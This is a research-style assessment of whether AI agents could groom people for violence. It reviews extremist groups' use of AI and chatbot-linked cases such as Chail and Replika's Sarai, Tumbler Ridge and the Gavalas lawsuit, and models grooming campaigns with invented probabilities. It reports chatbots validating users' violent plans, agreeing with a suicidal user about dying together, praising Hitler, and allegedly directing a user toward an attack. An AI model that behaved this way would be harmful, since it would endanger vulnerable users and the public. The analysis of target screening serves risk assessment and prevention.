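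The former members described using AI mainly for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past attacks, rather than for recruitment. The factions had accounts, money, training and people assigned to AI work, which is much of what an operator would need to groom people for violence, but they apparently used these resources for other purposes.

One likely reason is that Boko Haram already had recruiters. IBTimes UK's *Boko Haram terrorists 'recruited by friends and family', not imams* describes an earlier study of 119 former members, many of whom said that friends or relatives had brought them in. An AI agent could not easily replace those ties. Boko Haram also fights a local insurgency and has less use for strangers in distant countries than Islamic State's virtual planners had, so its choices may be a poor guide to those of a group that wants attacks abroad. As Ingram points out, Juelich's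 evidence is testimony, with no server logs to support it. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so only a few people may have known about some uses.

Groups that recruit at a distance are also interested in AI. Neves reports that in June 2025 Islamic State Khorasan Province described AI as a morally neutral tool and advised supporters on which products to use. Other Islamic State supporters have discussed models built or altered for criminal use. This is good evidence of curiosity, but it contains no sign of an agent that befriends strangers.

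The Com is a more worrying setting because its members already groom and blackmail teenagers. Neves found sellers advertising AI tools in its channels. One channel announced a partnership with the developer of an assistant that would search databases for "victims", and another product was advertised as able to uncover a person's private details in seconds. Such tools could help members find people and gain leverage over them, but the assistant was still in development, and the advertisements don't show that anyone has used either tool. On a hacking forum, Neves also found an automated calling system whose seller claimed that it could hold conversations and rank people by how likely they were to fall for a scam. Neves suggests that extremists could use it for recruitment but gives no example of anyone doing so.

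### Chatbots that voice extremist views

Extremist chatbots exist. Investigators at Graphika, a company that studies social media, found several that imitated dead or imprisoned Islamic State militants, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report published by Dawn. The investigators couldn't tell whether Islamic State or its supporters had made them. Sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't apply to them, have promoted a chatbot that gives legal advice. Neves thinks its bad advice could lead users into conflicts with the courts that make them feel more aggrieved.

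On Character.ai, thousands of people have talked to personas based on serial killers and school shooters. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, doubts that this usually leads to violence and compares much of it to people's long-standing fascination with notorious murderers. He also cites a more troubling claim from Matt Kriner, the head of an institute that studies digital extremism, that would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine shooters as chatbots and talked to them. But these users created the chatbots themselves, so nobody was grooming them.

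A mainstream chatbot can voice extremist views even if no one intends it to recruit people. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Many people could have seen those posts, but they were closer to propaganda than to a relationship with a user.

A chatbot persona on a public app can't approach anyone, and its creator may have no way to learn which users are becoming willing to commit violence. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to someone who released such a persona for that purpose.

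### Claims without a case

The strongest claim that automated grooming is already happening came from FBI director Kash Patel. In September 2025 he told a Senate committee that people in nihilistic online communities were releasing chatbots that could do "the work" faster than humans. Patel may know of investigations that aren't public, but when Allen examined the remark in December 2025, there was no public information about any. It is also unclear what Patel meant by "the work". Members of 764 mostly coerce teenagers into harming themselves or producing sexual images, so his description could be accurate even if no chatbot has pushed anyone to attack another person.

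Platform moderators interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) also said that recruitment bots for violent extremism already existed and that malign actors ran some of them. One interviewee gave an example, but it involved a chatbot designed to be supportive, which encouraged a user who had already talked of carrying out an attack. Moderators see much that never reaches the public, so their claim deserves some weight, but nobody can check it without a named bot, operator or target.

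Catherine De Bolle, the former head of Europol, told ABC News that AI, new technology and the number of young people online together made "heaven for criminal networks". Her remark is limited evidence that AI has been used to groom people for violence, because she cited no cases or figures and didn't say that AI was doing the recruiting.

*AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025) covers a report from the Middle East Media Research Institute, a Washington organisation that monitors jihadist media. The report lists recruitment among the activities that jihadists increasingly use AI to expand. Recruitment here could include making a video in another language, which is very different from managing a relationship with one person.

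### How close did the near-cases come?

The table grades the closest cases by which of the chain's six stages involved AI. It separates work AI did alone from work where it assisted people, because an operator with few staff gains far more when AI works alone. The cases include the Telegram dating bots that Russian investigators blamed for drawing young people into arson.

| Near-case | AI by itself | AI assisting people | Known result |
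|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Making contact | Gaining trust, creating pressure, obtaining agreement | Payments, on an unverified scale |
| Network of over 100 political accounts | Making contact | Unclear | Reached tens of thousands of accounts |
| Personas encouraging an influencer | None known | Making contact | No known change in behaviour |
| Russian dating bots | Possibly making contact | Unclear | Arson, according to investigators |
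| Chatbots imitating Islamic State militants | Possibly gaining trust and changing beliefs | None known | None known |
| Assistant advertised in The Com | Finding a target, if it works | None known | None known |

Date Bait covers the most stages, but the targets agreed to hand over money, not to commit violence. The dating bots are the only entry in which the target went on to commit a serious crime for the operator, but they may have been simple scripts with no language model. If a court record showed that an AI model had conducted those conversations, this would be very close to a confirmed case, although the crime was property damage and human handlers probably ran the later stages.

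### Why is there no confirmed case?

Operators may not be interested in using AI to groom people for violence. The groups that most want violence often use AI for other purposes, as Boko Haram did, while the scam networks with the most practice at automated conversation want money. Devices seized from violent groups would be the best test. If they held years of AI use and detailed training material but no attempt to automate recruitment, a lack of interest would become the most likely explanation for those groups. The advertisements in The Com are some evidence against this explanation, because the people who would buy such tools already groom others.

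Human recruiters may also be effective enough that extremists don't need AI. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, note that extremists spent years building recruitment pipelines on social media before the platforms had moderation teams. They did that without generative AI. Human recruitment continues. Dawn cites a security source who said that France had identified a dozen handlers from Islamic State's Khorasan branch who were trying to persuade young men in Europe who wanted to join the group abroad to attack at home instead.

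Russia's phone fraudsters are a better test of this explanation. Their operators want attacks, their method works, and they need a lot of labour, since one target can take more than a hundred calls. If they automated their thefts but kept using human callers to organise arson, that would suggest that human callers still do something valuable that AI can't. If AI voices began to appear in the arson cases, their earlier absence would look like slow adoption of the technology.

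Operators may have tried and failed, but large-scale failures should leave traces because any target who wasn't persuaded could report the approach. Suppose that one target in 1,000 would lead to a public report of an AI agent urging violence. The chance of no reports would then be about 0.7% (0.999^5000) after 5,000 targets and about 95% after 50. On this assumption, the absence of reports is strong evidence against a large failed campaign but almost no evidence against a small one.

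The true reporting rate could be far lower. Most people would stop replying before the agent mentioned violence, and would remember only a tiresome stranger or a suspected scam. If only one target in 100,000 produced a report, there would be a 95% chance of no reports even after 5,000 approaches. An operator's own records would be much better evidence than a lack of reports. Logs showing that thousands of conversations ended at the same stage would be evidence that the method fails there.

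A case may also have occurred without anyone recognising it. An operator who uses an open-weight model leaves no record with an AI company. Investigators may find messages on an attacker's phone, but the text alone may not show whether a person or a machine wrote them, and an attacker who believed the friendship was real couldn't tell police. Even human contacts can take a long time to identify, as in the Australian plot whose overseas handlers turned out to be undercover police.

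Official statistics are unlikely to reveal a case of AI grooming. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that some nihilistic violence can be counted as ordinary crime. Investigators could look for missed cases by revisiting attacks in which the attacker had an unidentified online friend and trying to trace the friend's account. A server seized from an operator could show whether AI was used to groom each person that operator had contacted. If these searches kept finding human recruiters, hidden AI grooming would become less plausible.

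There has also been little time for cases to appear. Anthropic first documented a largely autonomous hacking campaign, by suspected state-backed attackers, in November 2025. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working among every class of hacker it investigated, including lone individuals. The first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came in July 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Neves finds that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in using AI, though people who belong to both groups can pass the methods on. If automated grooming lags behind automated hacking, we would expect few or no cases by the end of 2026, even if the method works.

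Few people have probably made a serious attempt. The people most skilled at automated deception have had little reason to want violence, and those who do want it have had less skill or easier ways to bring it about. If so, a few attempts may have gone undiscovered, but an established, large-scale practice is unlikely. A single operator with both the skill and the motive would be enough to change this assessment.

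## What do attacks linked to chatbots show when no recruiter was involved?

There is no confirmed case of an operator using AI to groom an attacker, so the nearest evidence comes from people who turned to a chatbot on their own and then attacked someone or came close to it. Nobody was steering these chatbots toward violence, but the cases show how some unstable or angry people respond to an AI confidant, which researchers can't safely test on volunteers.

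Some attackers used a chatbot only as a planning tool, while others treated it as a companion whose replies may have encouraged them. Only the companion cases are relevant to grooming.

The records also vary in quality. A judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence about Chail, but much of what people say about the American and Canadian cases comes from lawsuits, which present one side's claims before a court has tested them.

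### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describe the months before the arrest in unusual detail.

Chail's plan predated his relationship with the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had come up with it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, and that he had applied for some police and army jobs to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined the companion app Replika on 2 December, about three weeks before the attack, and created a chatbot called Sarai. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, but found that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

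Chail was lonely and depressed. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died and the Army had turned him down. Since childhood he had experienced four figures he called angels, three men and a woman, who may have begun as imaginary comforters after sexual abuse. He came to believe that Sarai was the woman. He therefore saw the chatbot as someone who already mattered to him, an advantage a stranger's AI agent would not normally have.

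Sarai's replies to Chail were inconsistent. On 11 December he said he would probably die achieving his purpose, and Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later it said it didn't think he was mad or delusional. On 22 December he asked about going after his target sooner than planned, and it told him this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

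Chail had doubts about the relationship. "You love me because it's your programming," he wrote on 18 December, and Sarai confirmed that it was a robot. The next day it said their love was real, and he carried on. This fits the evidence that people can stay attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, though by then Chail was losing touch with reality.

Two psychiatrists who disagreed about much else both thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have affected Chail's intentions. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to give. Chail told him that the prospect of being with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor". Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic, but said the app's supportive programming may have reinforced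 his intentions. Neither said that Chail would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

Chail gave the chatbot a smaller role in his own explanations. He speculated to Dr Brown that he probably wouldn't have committed the offence if the Ministry of Defence Police had hired him. In his journal, he wrote that not much could have stopped him.

Sarai may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and decided to surrender. He had a reason to claim that he stopped voluntarily, and an officer with a taser confronted him before he dropped the crossbow. But Hilliard accepted that this memory made Chail abandon the plan. If so, a chatbot's remark influenced him two weeks later, when he was armed and close to his target.

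Chail's secrecy is also relevant to grooming. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. On 5 December he told the chatbot, which could not call the police, that he was an assassin. He sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing his plan only four minutes before he surrendered. In most of the lone attacks that researchers have studied, someone nearby knew about the attacker's beliefs or intentions.

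Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital.

### Pirkkala and Florida State: chatbots as planning tools

ASIS International reports that the Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed three girls in 2025, a student at a school in Pirkkala, had spent months using a chatbot to work on his manifesto and his plan. The chatbot's replies may have made the attack seem more reasonable or more achievable. But millions of people would now use a chatbot for a writing task like this, and we can't tell from the time he spent whether the replies changed his mind about anything.

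His other behaviour suggests he cared most about a human audience. According to Cook, the boy allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked people on social media to save the video until his release. Someone who wants to impress his peers may find a chatbot useful without seeking its approval.

The evidence of a personal bond is weaker still in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. According to News Radio 610's *AI Report* (2026), a former student allegedly used a chatbot to plan it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT supplied information about earlier mass shootings, weapons and campuses, and that the company misled the public about its safety. He also reportedly accuses OpenAI of designing an addictive system, particularly for minors. That accusation concerns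 users in general and doesn't establish that the suspect had grown attached to ChatGPT or got the idea from it. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had not commented on the lawsuit but had repeated its earlier positions on similar issues.

Groups can also use chatbots to plan attacks. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The members of a cell have already found one another and agreed on violence, so they don't need a chatbot to befriend them. Help with planning can make an attack deadlier, and an operator might value it at the last stage of the chain, but it isn't evidence that an AI can or can't bring someone to that stage.

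### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that went to a chatbot

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar, then under 18, had talked to ChatGPT about weapons in June 2025. OpenAI's automated review system flagged the conversations. Employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and the company decided not to. That decision has since led to new reporting rules. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned the account eight months before the attack for discussing gun violence extensively.

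On 9 March, the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was still critically injured, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning". Other victims and families sued in a federal court in California in April, claiming that the company knowingly covered up a dangerous product for profit. ASIS International reports a further claim that ChatGPT had acted as the shooter's confidant and ally. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. The debate among OpenAI's staff shows that some of them were worried, but not that they knew of a planned attack.

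Published accounts include far more of what the shooter wrote to ChatGPT than of what it wrote back. They are good evidence that a future attacker disclosed violent thoughts to a chatbot, but they don't settle whether the chatbot strengthened those thoughts, because its replies would matter most for judging that.

The attack came eight months after the ban, which is some evidence against a strong influence from the chatbot. In the experiments on political opinion, more than half of an AI's persuasive effect had faded after one month, and a separate study found little of it left after five to ten months. However, a banned user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and long, personal conversations may leave a deeper impression than a few minutes of political argument. There were also signs of trouble outside the chats. Canadian police said they had visited the family's home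 several times over concerns about the shooter's mental health.

### The Gavalas lawsuit: did a chatbot propose the violence?

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas filed the lawsuit whose allegations most resemble grooming. He sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who had killed himself the previous October. According to the complaint, Jonathan began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as shopping and writing. His father alleges that Gemini came to present itself as Jonathan's conscious and loving wife, drew him into a delusion and sent him, armed, to a place near Miami's airport to carry out an attack. The attack never took place, and Jonathan died a few days later.

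Google said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can interrupt a fantasy with a warning and then continue the fantasy in its next reply, as Sarai did with Chail.

If the full record supported the complaint, the Gavalas case would be the best evidence so far that a model can lead someone with no known violent aim close to carrying out an attack. Chail had his own purpose, and the suspects in Pirkkala and Florida apparently had theirs, but Gavalas's father claims that the chatbot supplied his son's purpose and that his son acted on it within weeks.

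But a complaint quotes the passages that help the plaintiff, and both the user and the chatbot shape a long role-play. If Jonathan introduced the enemies and missions and Gemini elaborated on them, the case would look more like Chail's. The complete conversation, in order, could show who first suggested violence, but it would still be evidence about only one man in a severe crisis.

### What do the case collections count?

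Several organisations have collected cases like these, each with its own rules for what to include. ICCT counts at least eleven plots, though it also says it analysed twelve. It includes only plots in which generative AI played an operational part and excludes cases where people used it just for propaganda. Its opening example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. A plot can therefore enter public discussion of AI and terrorism before anyone has been hurt or a court has heard the evidence.

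Tech Against Terrorism's tracker is broader. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), Germany's crime-prevention congress, describes it as covering public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI "acted as an operational assistant". It records more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and more than 70 deaths in attacks linked to AI. Some or all of those attacks might have killed as many people without AI.

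*Artificially Assisted Gun Violence*, a white paper from the American gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, focuses on the weapon rather than the ideology and includes suicides as well as attacks on other people. It was out by 29 September 2026, when Knighton (2026) covered it for a gun-rights website in *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots*. According to News Radio 610, Everytown claims that AI is making mass shootings worse and cites the Florida State case as an example. One shooting can't establish that claim, because doing so would require a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

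These totals shouldn't be added together, because the same attack can qualify for more than one collection. ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism both select cases involving operational help, so their collections provide much more evidence about chatbots as planning tools than as companions. A case like Chail's, in which the chatbot's emotional role mattered most, might not meet their criteria.

The collections suggest that attackers are using AI more often. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise, and the German broadcaster DW cites their review on attackers' use of AI to plan, research and prepare. We would expect some rise even if AI had no effect on violence, because nearly everybody was using it more. Police and journalists have also learned to look for it.

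### How might a chatbot strengthen an intention?

The argument that chatbots can cause attacks starts with a user who already has a grievance or a half-formed plan and mentions it to a chatbot. A sycophantic model tends to treat the idea as understandable. The user feels relieved, comes back and says more. As the user grows attached to the chatbot, its approval matters more, and they may spend less time with people who would object. The idea can then go unchallenged for weeks, whereas a friend might have called it insane straight away.

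On this account, the chatbot doesn't have to come up with the idea of violence or argue for it. Chail asked Sarai whether he was mad, and a worried friend would probably have answered differently than Sarai did. Experiments support parts of the account. People become more confident in a wrong guess when a chatbot gives them examples that fit it, and they become less willing to make up after a quarrel when a chatbot takes their side.

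Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment) warned that chatbots built to keep people engaged often validate what users think, which is risky for people with severe psychiatric conditions. Twenty-one American prosecutors raised the same concern on 3 December 2026, when they wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for stronger safeguards. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they argued that chatbots mirror what users write, create an echo chamber and so "validate users' harmful impulses".

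One mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas led to those letters. The suicides are serious evidence that a chatbot can fail someone in despair, but weaker evidence about murder. A suicidal person has to overcome the fear of death, while someone who plans to kill also has to overcome the moral objection to hurting others. Members of 764 likewise got teenagers to harm themselves much more often than to attack anyone else.

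Chail's case combines the two, because he expected to die and his wish to be with Sarai after death made that easier to accept. If an attacker expects to be killed, anything that makes death more attractive may also remove a reason not to attack. This would not apply to attackers who plan to escape or want to enjoy their notoriety afterwards.

Population-level evidence is sparse. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence of a general causal link between chatbots' design and emotional or relational harm, partly because the technology is so new. It also found a growing number of studies that report a correlation between chatbot use and such harms. Researchers can't yet establish what causes these harms, so they are unlikely to establish soon what causes attacks linked to chatbots, which are much rarer and therefore harder to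 study.

### Would these people have attacked anyway?

Prior intent is the simplest alternative explanation, and it is strongest in Chail's case, because he made a purchase for the attack on 9 November and didn't start using the chatbot until 2 December. The chatbot could still have affected whether he went through with the plan. Many people imagine violence and some prepare for it, and attackers often take months to move from one to the other. During that time, some people drop the idea because they lose their nerve, find a job or fall in love. Encouragement that kept someone from dropping it would be a cause of the attack, even though the idea came first.

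Prior intent can also explain why such people talk to chatbots. Someone who has decided to hurt others can't easily discuss it with family and may look for a listener who won't object. The conversations would then be a result of the intention. Chail's remark that he lied to almost everyone except Sarai fits this explanation as well as the idea that Sarai was influencing him.

Dramatic cases also receive nearly all the attention. When an attacker's phone contains a long conversation with a chatbot, detectives, reporters and lawyers read it. Nobody examines the phone of someone who typed out a threat in fury, received a calming reply and went to bed. The public knows about Chail's case because he reached the castle. If he had remembered Sarai's words a week earlier and stayed at home, the public would not have heard about a case in which a chatbot may have prevented violence.

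AI now has more than a billion users, and some of them will kill regardless of what chatbots say. The world's homicide rate is between five and six per 100,000 people a year. If a billion users killed at only a tenth of that rate, they would commit more than 5,000 killings a year without any influence from AI. It is therefore unsurprising that a few dozen attackers had used chatbots. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the collections of cases leave out most ordinary murders, but they show why counting cases can't reveal whether chatbots have an effect on violence.

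The same arithmetic can't rule out an effect. If chatbots increased those 5,000 killings by 2%, 100 more people would die each year, and nobody could tell from the individual cases which deaths those were.

A better study would compare attackers with similar people who did not attack. If 30 of 100 attackers had confided violent thoughts to a chatbot, and so had 30 of 100 non-attackers with comparable grievances, crises and criminal records, that would be no sign of an effect. If only 10 of the non-attackers had done so, the odds of having confided would be nearly four times as high among the attackers. But this could still be because people already determined to attack wanted to confide in something that would keep their plans secret, so researchers would also need to know whether the conversations came before the intention to attack. AI companies hold many of the records researchers could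 use to find out.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that a companion chatbot contributed to Chail's attempt, but not that it was the main cause. Two psychiatrists on different sides of the case thought it might have contributed, and Chail named the chatbot, Sarai, as part of his motivation. For Pirkkala and Florida State, the available evidence concerns assistance. For Tumbler Ridge and Gavalas, whether a chatbot contributed depends on conversations that courts have not yet fully examined.

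### What would change if someone were steering?

An operator's agent would differ from Sarai mainly by being more consistent. Within two weeks, Sarai told Chail both that his purpose was to live and that it was fine to act early. An operator would try to remove the first message, which is the one that stopped Chail if his account is right, and repeat the second.

Yet Sarai's expressions of concern for his life may also have been part of its appeal. An agent that never expressed concern, and steered him back to the attack whenever he drifted from it, might have seemed less loving. Human recruiters also have to seem caring while pushing someone toward violence, and some succeed, but none of these cases tests whether a machine can.

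An operator would also have to supply a goal. Chail chose his own victim and date and wanted approval. Persuading him to attack someone else for another person's reasons would have been a different task. Islamic State's planners sometimes redirected willing people, as al-Sudani did with Lutchman, but those recruits already admired the organisation and its cause. The Gavalas case is the only one of these in which a chatbot is alleged to have supplied the goal, which makes its full record important for assessing this threat.

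These cases are more worrying for what they suggest about secrecy. Chail and Van Rootselaar both told a chatbot things that could have alarmed a relative or a teacher. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a company can notice such disclosures when it runs the model on its own computers. An operator running an open-weight model would receive them instead of a company, and would know which targets were becoming serious.

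The rarity of these cases also suggests that an operator might expect few attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that companion chatbots contribute to ten attacks a year among a billion AI users, or one for every 100 million users. An operator with 10,000 targets who were typical users could then expect 0.0001 attacks a year. Steering that made each target a thousand times more likely to attack would raise this to 0.1, or one attack every ten years.

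But most users want help with homework or email. If only one in 20 treats a chatbot as a confidant, and all ten attacks come from that group, the same calculation gives two attacks a year. An operator who could pick out people as isolated and as close to violence as Chail would cause even more. The result depends almost entirely on how well the operator can choose targets and how much steering increases the risk of an attack, and no one has measured either in any case so far.

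## How many people could automated grooming reach, and how many attacks might follow?

An AI agent could write to millions of strangers, but very few of them would ever attack anyone. An estimate that starts with those few can use a shorter version of the formula for the six-stage chain:

*A* = *S* × P(engage) × P(trust | engage) × P(agree | trust) × P(act | agree)

- *A* is the expected number of attacks, meaning the average if the operator could run the same campaign many times. It can be a fraction.
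- *S* is the number of susceptible people the agent contacts. Someone is susceptible if a relationship of this kind could bring them to attack another person.
- P(engage) is the chance that a susceptible person replies and keeps talking.
- P(trust | engage) is the chance that someone who engages comes to value and rely on the relationship.
- P(agree | trust) is the chance that someone who trusts the agent commits to a particular attack. Any change of belief, or any pressure, counts as part of this step.
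- P(act | agree) is the chance that someone who agrees carries out the attack before losing their nerve and before anyone stops them.

The estimate needs separate terms for agreeing with violence and acting on it, because supporters of violence rarely take part in it. *Beyond binary*, a study of the different roles people play in terrorism, cites research which found that even among people convicted of jihadist-inspired terrorism in the United States, most had not helped to plan or carry out an attack.

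### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an operator looks for targets among 10 million people, of whom 100 are susceptible. The operator's screen for susceptible people catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. All these numbers, and the chances in the table, are invented.

| Step | Chance | Susceptible people remaining |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
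| Flagged and contacted | 90% | 90 |
| Engage | 10% | 9 |
| Come to trust the agent | 20% | 1.8 |
| Agree to an attack | 25% | 0.45 |
| Act | 50% | 0.225 |

The campaign would cause an average of 0.225 attacks, or about one for every four or five campaigns. If the targets act independently, there is an 80% chance of no attack.

The screen also flags 99,999 people who are not susceptible, so the agent writes to 100,089 people in total. If one contact in 10,000 leads to a report to a platform or the police, the operator can expect about ten reports.

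If 1,000 people in the population are susceptible and everything else is unchanged, the expected number of attacks is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is about 90%. The number of reports stays at about ten because nearly all the messages still go to people who aren't susceptible.

The CNA database covers 319 people who carried out domestic extremist attacks in the United States over 20 years, or about one attacker a year for every 20 million people. At that rate, ten million people would produce about 0.5 attackers a year without any grooming. In this rough comparison, a year-long campaign with the invented numbers above would add 0.225 attacks, a large increase.

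But some of the groomed attackers might have attacked anyway. The targets most willing to go along with an agent are probably also among the most likely to turn violent without one. If half of the groomed attacks would have happened regardless, the campaign would add only about 0.11 attacks.

### Why most targets would be the wrong people

If about one person in 100,000 is susceptible, then even with a screen that catches 90% of susceptible people and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, only about one in 1,100 of the people flagged will be susceptible. This is called the base-rate problem, and it arises because 1% of a very large group is far more people than 90% of a tiny one.

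Counter-terrorism has the same problem. *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a hypothetical system that searches a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events for ten real plots. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce a billion false alarms for every real plot.

More accurate screens also produce many false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes slides, possibly from 2011 or 2012, about an American programme that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for couriers. The programme could reduce its false alarm rate to 0.18% only by missing half of the real couriers, and it would still have wrongly flagged about 99,000 people.

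In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) showed that criminals face this problem too. A scammer can waste time on someone who will never pay, just as a detective can waste time investigating an innocent person. He calculated that when suitable victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall a thousandfold.

### How well can software identify vulnerable people?

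No published study measures how well software can identify people who could be groomed for violence. The nearest large body of research concerns suicide and self-harm, which are also rare and hard to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and study design, the algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm or kill themselves, and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of the others.

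One way to compare screens is by their likelihood ratio, the share of true cases a screen flags divided by the share of everyone else it flags. The invented screen has a ratio of 90. Spittal and colleagues found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They calculated that if one person in 10,000 was at risk, even a screen with a ratio of 10 would be right about only 0.1% of the people it flagged. In the example, only one person in 100,000 is susceptible.

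Suppose the operator's screen performed more like these, catching 45% of susceptible people and wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The agent would contact about 500,000 people, of whom 45 would be susceptible. Expected attacks would halve to 0.11, and expected reports would rise to 50. The operator could therefore expect about 440 reports per attack, compared with 44 in the original example.

Even this may overstate what an operator could do, because most of the suicide studies used medical records, which contain diagnoses and past hospital visits that an outsider usually can't see. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* used only what people had written online. Its best models would rank a randomly chosen person at risk above a randomly chosen person not at risk about 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is much too weak to find one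 person in 100,000.

Extremists' own conversations are also difficult to interpret. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* searched their chats for language associated with violence. The search produced so many false positives that researchers had to check the results by hand, and many messages remained ambiguous even then. The method relied largely on matching words. Today's language models are much better at using context and may well get better results, but they still can't extract information that a person never wrote down.

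An agent would also learn more about people once they replied, so its guesses about them might improve during the conversation. No study has measured how much they would improve, and the operator would have to risk contacting people first.

Herley describes training a better screen as a Catch-22, because an attacker needs an accurate screen to find rare victims but has to find many victims to make the screen accurate. This would be worse for someone trying to cause violence. A scammer knows within weeks who has paid, while the operator in the example would most likely finish a campaign of 100,000 contacts without a single success to learn from.

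### What automation makes cheap

A human recruiter loses time on people wrongly flagged as susceptible. Suppose the 99,999 such people in the example respond to friendliness in the same way as the susceptible ones. About 10,000 people would then engage with the agent and 2,000 would come to trust it, fewer than two of them susceptible. If each of those 2,000 friendships took 20 hours, a human recruiter would need about 20 years of full-time work, nearly all of it spent on people who would never hurt anyone. An AI agent could hold the same conversations simultaneously for the price of the computing.

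In Herley's model, approaching everybody is worthwhile only if the share of suitable targets is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of a failed attempt and *G* is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of people are suitable, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost. If one person in 100,000 is suitable, the gain must be more than about 100,000 times the cost.

A careful criminal therefore leaves most potential victims alone. In one of Herley's examples, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 people who would fall for a fraud, but it is worth approaching only 80 of them, because finding the rest would waste too much effort on people who wouldn't. When an attempt takes no effort, as is nearly true of spam, the criminal no longer has this reason to leave anyone alone.

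AI could bring the labour cost of grooming close to zero, but each person wrongly contacted could still report it. If the operator in the example contacted all 10 million people without screening them, the expected number of attacks would rise only from 0.225 to 0.25, while reports would rise from about ten to 1,000. Screening would therefore help the operator by reducing exposure, even though it would slightly lower the expected number of attacks.

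The estimate of ten reports may also be too low, because it uses the same reporting rate, one in 10,000, for a friendly greeting and a suggestion of violence. The agent eventually has to bring up violence, and most of the 2,000 people who trust it would probably be horrified. If it did so with all of them and one in 20 reported it, there would be 100 reports, and they would be harder to dismiss than complaints about an annoying stranger.

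The model also assumes that the wrongly flagged people have no chance of attacking anyone. There are so many of them that even a one-in-a-million chance each would add 0.1 attacks, almost half the number expected from the 90 susceptible people.

### Which unknowns matter most?

Some of our guesses for the formula's terms could be further off than others. The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the rest at their original values. The ranges are also invented, but they are wider where there is less evidence.

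| Input | Original value | Low value and expected attacks | High value and expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people in the population | 100 | 10: 0.023 | 1,000: 2.25 |
| Share the screen catches | 90% | 45%: 0.11 | 100%: 0.25 |
| Chance of engaging | 10% | 1%: 0.023 | 30%: 0.68 |
| Chance of trusting | 20% | 5%: 0.056 | 50%: 0.56 |
| Chance of agreeing | 25% | 0.1%: 0.0009 | 50%: 0.45 |
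| Chance of acting | 50% | 5%: 0.023 | 80%: 0.36 |

The estimate ranges from one attack per nine million or so campaigns, if every input takes its low value, to 60 attacks per campaign, if every input takes its high value. The inputs are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme, but the range shows that any single figure deserves little confidence.

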